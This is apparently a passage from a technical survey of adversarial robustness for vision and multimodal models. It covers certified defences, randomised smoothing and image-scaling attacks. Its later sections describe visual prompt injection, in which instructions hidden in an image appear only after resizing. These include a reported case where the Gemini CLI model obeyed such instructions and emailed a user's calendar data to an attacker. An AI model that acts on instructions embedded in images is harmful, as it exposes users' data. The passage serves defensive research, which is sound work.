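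The method can fail when a small detail determines the class. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, November 2026) applied it to German traffic signs. One mask can hide the digits of a speed limit, making signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, the defence had 96.1% clean accuracy but only 4.8% certified accuracy. Training the network on images partly hidden by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre, raised certified accuracy to 60.0%. The improvement over *PatchCleanser*'s original recipe is probably smaller, because that recipe already included training on partly hidden images, whereas the 4.8% comes from a network without it.

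### A higher figure without a complete proof

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for 2% patches, 13.4 points above *PatchCleanser*. It uses only one round of masks, arranged so that every possible patch is covered by six of them. If the model's answers on the masked images disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

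Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover every patch, but not that this rule returns the correct answer. Suppose the six masks that hide the patch give "dog", one other mask also gives "dog", and the patch changes all the other answers to "cat". "Dog" then appears seven times instead of six, so the defence returns the majority answer, "cat". They also report a higher certified accuracy when only one mask covers each patch than when six do (78.6% against 74.0%, for 3% patches), although with one mask an attacker could influence every answer but one.

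The 75.5% is therefore not a proven lower limit. It is close to the 74.3% that *PatchCleanser* measured for Minority Reports, a defence that guarantees only to detect a patch, not to recover the right answer. The best fully proven figure for 2% patches is probably 64.9%, which Lyu and colleagues quote for a transformer trained on partly hidden images with an improved method.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

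Hiding pixels gives no guarantee when the attacker slightly changes the whole image, because every band and every masked copy then contains part of the perturbation. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses random noise instead of masks to defend against such attacks. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

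Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the classifier gives the most common class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability into a distance on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. If σ is 0.25 and the classifier answers "dog" for 97.7% of the noisy copies and "cat" for the rest, R is 0.125 × (2 + 2) = 0.5.

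To prove this, Cohen and colleagues identified the classifier that would lose the most "dog" answers when the attacker shifts the image. With two classes, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In the example, the boundary is two standard deviations, or 0.5, from the original image. A shift of exactly 0.5 centres the noisy copies on the boundary, so half of them are on the "dog" side, and any smaller shift leaves a majority there. Any other classifier with the same probabilities keeps at least as many "dog" answers, so the proof also applies to transformers, even though standard attention has no global Lipschitz bound.

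Randomised smoothing averages the classifier's answers over noisy copies of an image, whereas blurring averages neighbouring pixels and lets broad patterns through. The noise makes the distribution of copies of the attacked image overlap with that of the original, although each attacked copy still contains the perturbation. The amount of overlap depends only on the perturbation's L2 norm, so coarse patterns give the attacker no advantage. Knowing about the noise gives no advantage either, because the proof covers every perturbation within the radius.

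### How small the certified radius is

Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs, using more noise for the larger radii. The last column gives the change per colour value if the attacker spreads the whole L2 budget evenly over a 224×224-pixel image.

| Certified L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Even change per value, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
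| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 37% | 57% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 19% | 57% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 12% | 44% | 2.0 |

A guarantee against the usual ImageNet budget of four levels per value would need an L2 radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table. A proof at a radius of 1 still covers much larger changes to individual values if only a few of them change, such as 80 levels on each of ten values.

Higher resolution allows a larger certified radius, because a larger image remains recognisable under more noise. Averaging 4-by-4 blocks of a 224-pixel image reduces the noise by a factor of four, so the image can carry four times as much noise as a 56-pixel version with about the same loss of content, and its certified radius can be four times as large. The larger image has 16 times as many pixel values, so the certified change per value stays the same. This matches Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' argument that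 a fair L2 budget should grow with the square root of the number of values.

The defender can only estimate p_A from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 answers agree, this sample cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ. Classifying an image without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the model gave no answer 12% of the time. An attacker can raise this rate by making the top two classes nearly equally likely, even with a perturbation inside the certified radius.

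### Removing the noise before classification

An ordinary classifier performs poorly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues had to train a special one. Denoised smoothing instead puts a noise remover in front of an ordinary classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a publicly available diffusion model as the noise remover and BEiT, a large transformer, as the classifier, without retraining either.

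DiffPure, the diffusion filter tested by Guesmi and Shafique, also adds noise and removes it, but has no proof. Carlini and colleagues get their proof by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the image and applying Cohen and colleagues' formula to the result. They also run the diffusion model for only one step. Running all the steps took longer and made the classifier less accurate, probably because each step adds new noise and the model starts to add details that were not in the image.

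The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet at four L2 radii. The second row gives the highest figure that Carlini and colleagues list for earlier methods at each radius.

| Method | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 12% |
| Best earlier method | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 13.1% |

At a radius of 0.5, the diffusion model scored 14 points higher than the best earlier method and 38 points higher than an earlier form of denoised smoothing. Clean accuracy was 82.8%. Part of the gain probably comes from the classifier, BEiT, which is much stronger than ResNet-50 and had extra training data. At a radius of 3, the method did worse than the best specially trained models, perhaps because so much noise hides the object that the diffusion model's reconstruction is a guess.

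Later work has tried to correct the denoiser's errors. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing after the diffusion model and reaches 53.0% at a radius of 1.5. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) instead adapts the classifier to the differences between denoised and clean images. All these methods need thousands of passes through large models to certify one image.

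### Certificates from a single pass

If a network's Lipschitz constant is known, the defender can run the network once and calculate the certified radius from the top class's lead over the runner-up, without adding noise or taking a vote. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, explains the calculation. It is hard to keep the constant small without making the network too weak to classify well.

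Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks with up to two billion parameters in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. They left out attention because there is no simple bound on how much it can increase that distance. To pass information between neighbouring positions, the networks shift some of their features one step sideways, up or down. They combine features using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

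On ImageNet, the largest model had a certified accuracy of 22.4% at an L2 radius of 1, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier network of this type. Its clean accuracy was 41.0%. A version trained for a radius of 36/255 reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at that radius, but a change of that size, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level. Accuracy was still rising with model size, but for now Carlini and colleagues' 54.3% at a radius of 1 is far higher, although their certificate has a small chance of being wrong and requires 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

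### Guarantees for one kind of attack

A certificate for one kind of attack rarely carries over to another. If an attacker changes every value in a 32 × 32 pixel patch from black to white, the L2 distance is √(32 × 32 × 3), or about 55, far beyond any radius certified on ImageNet. Changing every pixel by a single level breaks *PatchCleanser*'s assumption that a mask can hide the whole perturbation. Neither certificate covers the small rotations and shifts that Bhojanapalli and colleagues used, since these can change most pixels by large amounts while leaving the object easy to recognise.

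## Image resizing and filtering in deployed systems

Deployed vision systems shrink many of the images they receive, for reasons unrelated to attackers. Many image classifiers accept only one input size, such as 224 by 224 pixels. Multimodal models accept more sizes, but larger images produce more tokens, which take more time and money to process. Providers therefore shrink large images to a set limit, and this may alter an attacker's image before it reaches the model.

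### How providers resize images

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charges one token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels in an image. According to its developer guide, *Vision*, models from Claude 4.7 onwards accept images of up to 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels on the longer side. Its other models accept up to 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels. Anthropic shrinks larger images to the biggest size that fits within both limits. On Claude Opus 5.5, a thousand images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels cost about $5, and a thousand 4K images cost about $19.

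OpenAI measures images in blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and lets developers choose a level of detail. On GPT-6 Astra, the "low" setting fits every image into a 512-pixel square. The default setting leaves nearly all images at full size and rejects those that need more than 30,000 blocks. Google's *Media resolution* describes a similar setting for Gemini 3 and 4 that limits the number of tokens per image. The limit ranges from 280 to 2,240 tokens, and the default is 1,120. *Media resolution* does not give the resulting image size in pixels.

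The table shows what Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules do to a 4K screenshot of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels.

| Model and setting | Size the model receives | Reduction per side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 × 1,449 | 1.5 times |
| Other Claude models | 1,456 × 819 | 2.6 times |
| GPT-5.4, default | 2,048 × 1,152 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, default | 3,840 × 2,160 | None |
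| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 288 | 7.5 times |

None of the three companies names its resampling method in these guides. The method determines how each pixel in the small image depends on the pixels in the large one, and with some methods the two images can show different things.

### How the small image can differ from the large one

Suppose a program reduces a row of eight pixels, all with a brightness of 200, to two pixels. A crude method keeps the third and seventh pixels and drops the rest. If an attacker lowers just those two to 20, the row becomes

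200, 200, 20, 200, 200, 200, 20, 200

and the reduced row is 20, 20. Three-quarters of the original pixels are bright, but the model receives only dark ones. If the program instead averages each group of four, both results are (200 + 200 + 20 + 200) / 4 = 155. To bring these averages down to 20, the attacker would have to darken the whole row, and the change would be obvious at full size.

With real images, the attacker can often leave most pixels unchanged. Bilinear interpolation, a common default, computes each small pixel from only the four nearest large ones. When it reduces a 2,000-pixel square to 299 pixels a side, it uses at most 4 × 299² = 357,604 of the four million pixels, or about 9%. An attacker can hide a second picture in those pixels, so that a person looking at the large image sees the first picture while the model receives the second. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, this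 attack does not make the model misclassify the picture it receives.

Xiao and colleagues first described these image-scaling attacks in 2017. Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, credit them with showing in 2019 that the resizing methods in common software such as OpenCV let attackers deceive neural networks and commercial cloud services.

In 2020, Quiring and colleagues traced the cause to how resizers combine averaging with sampling. A resizer takes a weighted average over a small window of pixels, then moves the window by a fixed distance. If that distance is greater than the window's width, the resizer never reads the pixels in between. Quiring and colleagues proposed a defence that uses the surrounding pixels to rebuild the ones the resizer will read. Another remedy, antialiasing, widens the window for larger reductions so that every pixel contributes to the result.

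In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) tested antialiasing on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. He resized each to 2,000 pixels a side and hid a second photograph in it, sized at 299 pixels to match the input of Inception-v3. He then shrank the images with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, first with its default bilinear method and then with antialiasing turned on. The table shows how often the networks correctly classified the visible and the hidden photograph. VGG16 takes 224-pixel images, so the attack was not designed for it.

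| Images and resizing | Inception-v3, visible photograph | Inception-v3, hidden photograph | VGG16, visible photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, default | 86.9% | – | 71.3% |
| Attacked, default | 0.2% | 86.6% | 34.3% |
| Clean, antialiased | 85.0% | – | 69.0% |
| Attacked, antialiased | 82.1% | 0.3% | 67.7% |

With the default resizing method, Inception-v3 classified the hidden photographs about as accurately as it normally classifies clean ones. With antialiasing, it recognised them no more often than chance. Antialiasing reduced accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points, and Lohn notes that resizing large images can be orders of magnitude slower with it. VGG16 never recognised the hidden photographs, so the attacker needs to know the target size. The attack still halved VGG16's accuracy on the visible photographs.

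Lohn's test did not include attacks adapted to the defence, but there is still a mathematical reason to expect antialiasing to work. When every pixel counts about equally, an attacker cannot replace the content of the small image without also changing the local average brightness of the large one. Antialiasing gives no such protection against adversarial perturbations, which can survive averaging.

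Lohn found that the TensorFlow and OpenCV libraries were vulnerable by default. The scikit-image library applied antialiasing unless a developer turned it off, and Pillow was harder to attack.

### Instructions that appear after resizing

Image-scaling attacks are more dangerous for multimodal models because the hidden picture can contain written instructions and some of these models can act on them. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes successful attacks on Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI assistant Genspark.

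The most serious demonstration used the Gemini CLI, a command-line tool. A user uploaded an image that looked harmless. When the system shrank the image, instructions appeared in it, and the model followed them by emailing the user's calendar data to the attacker. Two other weaknesses contributed to the attack. The tool showed no preview of the shrunken image, and its connection to Zapier, a service that links applications, approved every action without asking the user.

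Trail of Bits had to know each system's resizing method before attacking it, and worked it out by sending test patterns. Keeping the method secret is therefore weak protection. The company reports no success rates, so its demonstrations show that the attacks were possible but not how reliably they worked.

Google responded that the data theft depended on a user switching off a safeguard and did not affect the default configuration. Trail of Bits describes the automatic approval as the default for the Zapier connection. Both accounts can be true, since one concerns Google's tool and the other an add-on. Google's response does not address the resizing itself, which also let hidden text reach the model in the other products. Separately, Google lists user confirmation among the measures it can deploy quickly to protect its Workspace office software from injected instructions.

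In December 2025, Zeeshan and Satti reported an attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash that adjusts the image after each of the model's responses. They give a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks without this feedback. But their detailed results show rates of 87% and 91% for two search methods, using only 20 different images, and include no results for attacks without feedback.

Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible, but the average distances they report correspond to a typical change of 18 to 22 brightness levels per pixel value. They report no control test in which the model received the altered image without any shrinking, so some of the successes may not have depended on resizing.

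*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies a different way of hiding text. The letters form part of the coarse structure of a busy picture, such as foliage or woven cloth, and fine detail obscures them at full size. Shrinking the picture removes that detail, so the letters become visible.

Zhao and colleagues tested 300 images on four commercial models and counted a success if a model did not report the text at 512 pixels but did report it after they shrank the image. The average success rate was 58.8% at 64 pixels, 17.7% at 128, 6.9% at 224 and 5.6% at 336. None of the limits in the table of providers' rules would shrink a 512-pixel image. Reducing a 4,096-pixel image to 512 pixels would shrink it by the same factor as reducing a 512-pixel image to 64, but they did not test larger originals.

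They also tested AI agents on web pages containing the images. Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 67.7% of cases, compared with 37.3% for a baseline, but took actions that served the attacker in only 4.0%, compared with 2.3% for the baseline. For GPT-4o, the rate of such actions rose from 1.7% to 3.7%. In 300 cases, these differences amount to five or six actions per model.

Antialiasing cannot remove these letters, because they are present in the averages. In a separate test of 100 images on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a filter and 67% to 69% of the time with area averaging, a median filter, Gaussian blur, or JPEG compression followed by averaging.

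Zhao and colleagues' own defence, ScaleGuard, compares the full-size image with nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three resampling methods. It rejects the image if the smaller versions consistently show text that is absent at full size. On 70 attacked images, it reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. It rejected none of 70 clean images, but with so few images, the true false alarm rate could still be about 4%.

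They then gave the attacker access to the detector for one round of retraining. On 40 new images, the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it. The detector caught 27.5% of these images, down from 40.0% before the retraining, so further rounds might weaken it more. The success rates depend heavily on how closely the model's answer has to match the hidden text. Under a stricter standard, the first attack succeeded 15.7% of the time without a defence and 5.7% with ScaleGuard.

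### Filters in front of commercial models

Adversarial perturbations can reach a commercial model whether or not the provider resizes the image. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of transfer attacks on six commercial models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8.

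The attack used five open models to perturb each photograph so that its internal representation resembled that of a chosen target picture, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels. Each commercial model then described both images. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions at 0.5 or higher out of 1.

The table gives the average success rate of three attacks across the six models, with 100 image pairs per model. IAU-FOA is Jia and colleagues' own attack. ComDefend and DISCO are filters that use trained networks to clean an image.

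| Filter | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Bit-depth reduction to 4 bits | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total variation minimisation | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median, 3 by 3 | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

JPEG lowered the success rate by only about 5 percentage points for IAU-FOA and 8 for M-Attack-v2. In Yang and colleagues' tests on open models, attacks succeeded at most 12.8% of the time after JPEG. The difference may arise because Jia and colleagues optimised each perturbation on five image encoders at once, which may favour broad patterns that affect all five. The median filter was much more effective than JPEG and almost as effective as DISCO, so some of the attacks' effect probably still depended on fine detail.

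All three attacks were non-adaptive. Jia and colleagues measured only similarity to the target, not whether the model described the photograph correctly. They also did not report how the filters affected descriptions of clean images.

The success rates in the table are probably too high. Without filters, IAU-FOA succeeded 75.0% of the time against the same six models on the full set of 1,000 pairs, compared with 85.5% on the 100 pairs used for the table. The other two attacks also did about ten percentage points worse on the full set, so the 100 pairs seem to have been easier than average. This affects comparisons between filters less, because every filter was tested on the same pairs.

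Newer models were somewhat harder to fool. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues ran IAU-FOA without filters on five more models. The attack's success rate averaged 66.7%, with a low of 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna and a high of 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### What tests on closed systems can show

A successful attack on a commercial model is good evidence of a weakness, because the image worked despite whatever processing the provider applied at the time. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the model may resist the perturbation or the provider's resizing may have disrupted it by chance. If the resizing disrupted it, an attacker could design an image to survive that step. Outside researchers also cannot compute the model's gradients, so they cannot run the white-box adaptive attacks that defeated many earlier filters.

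Jia and colleagues started from 224-pixel images, which are too small to be affected by Anthropic's or OpenAI's published limits, so their results do not show whether a provider that shrinks a large photograph also removes a perturbation from it. Their comparison of filters is more informative, because any hidden processing should be much the same with and without a filter, provided the provider changes nothing between the two runs.

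Providers change how they process images. In 2025, Anthropic shrank any image whose longer side exceeded 1,568 pixels, but the limit for its newer models is now 2,576. OpenAI's default setting shrinks a 4K screenshot for GPT-5.4 but not for GPT-5.5. Published rules may also be incomplete. In *Strange image token counting with gemini-2.0-flash*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports token counts that did not match the documented way of dividing images into tiles. A test is therefore hard to repeat unless the researchers record the date, exact model version, image size and detail setting.

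### Measures for developers

Developers can avoid the provider's unknown resampling method by shrinking images themselves, with antialiasing, to a size the model accepts. Anthropic's companion guide, *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, gives the formula for that size and describes a setting that makes the service reject oversized images instead of shrinking them. Anthropic offers this to keep click coordinates accurate, but the setting also prevents the service from resizing images without the developer's knowledge.

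Trail of Bits recommends avoiding downscaling and limiting the size of uploads. A size limit helps because the attacker chooses how large the original is, which affects how much it is shrunk. Without antialiasing, bilinear interpolation reads two pixels in each direction for every pixel it produces, so it skips none when it shrinks each side by up to half. Anthropic accepts images of up to 8,000 pixels a side, and its formula for the newer models reduces a square image of that size to 1,932 pixels a side, a factor of 4.1. At that factor, a bilinear resizer without antialiasing would skip more than three-quarters of the pixels. Whether Anthropic's resizer skips any is unknown.

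Trail of Bits also warns against relying on the least vulnerable resizing method. Zhao and colleagues' results support this, since their letters survived every method tested. Antialiasing is still worth using because it blocks the simplest form of the attack with little downside.

Any system that transforms an image, including a command-line tool, should show the user the version that the model receives. A preview could have exposed the instructions in the Gemini CLI demonstration. But it works only if someone looks at it, and it does not help against perturbations like Jia and colleagues', which leave the photograph looking ordinary. Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be a system design in which text in an image cannot trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval. This limits the damage even when a hidden instruction reaches the model.
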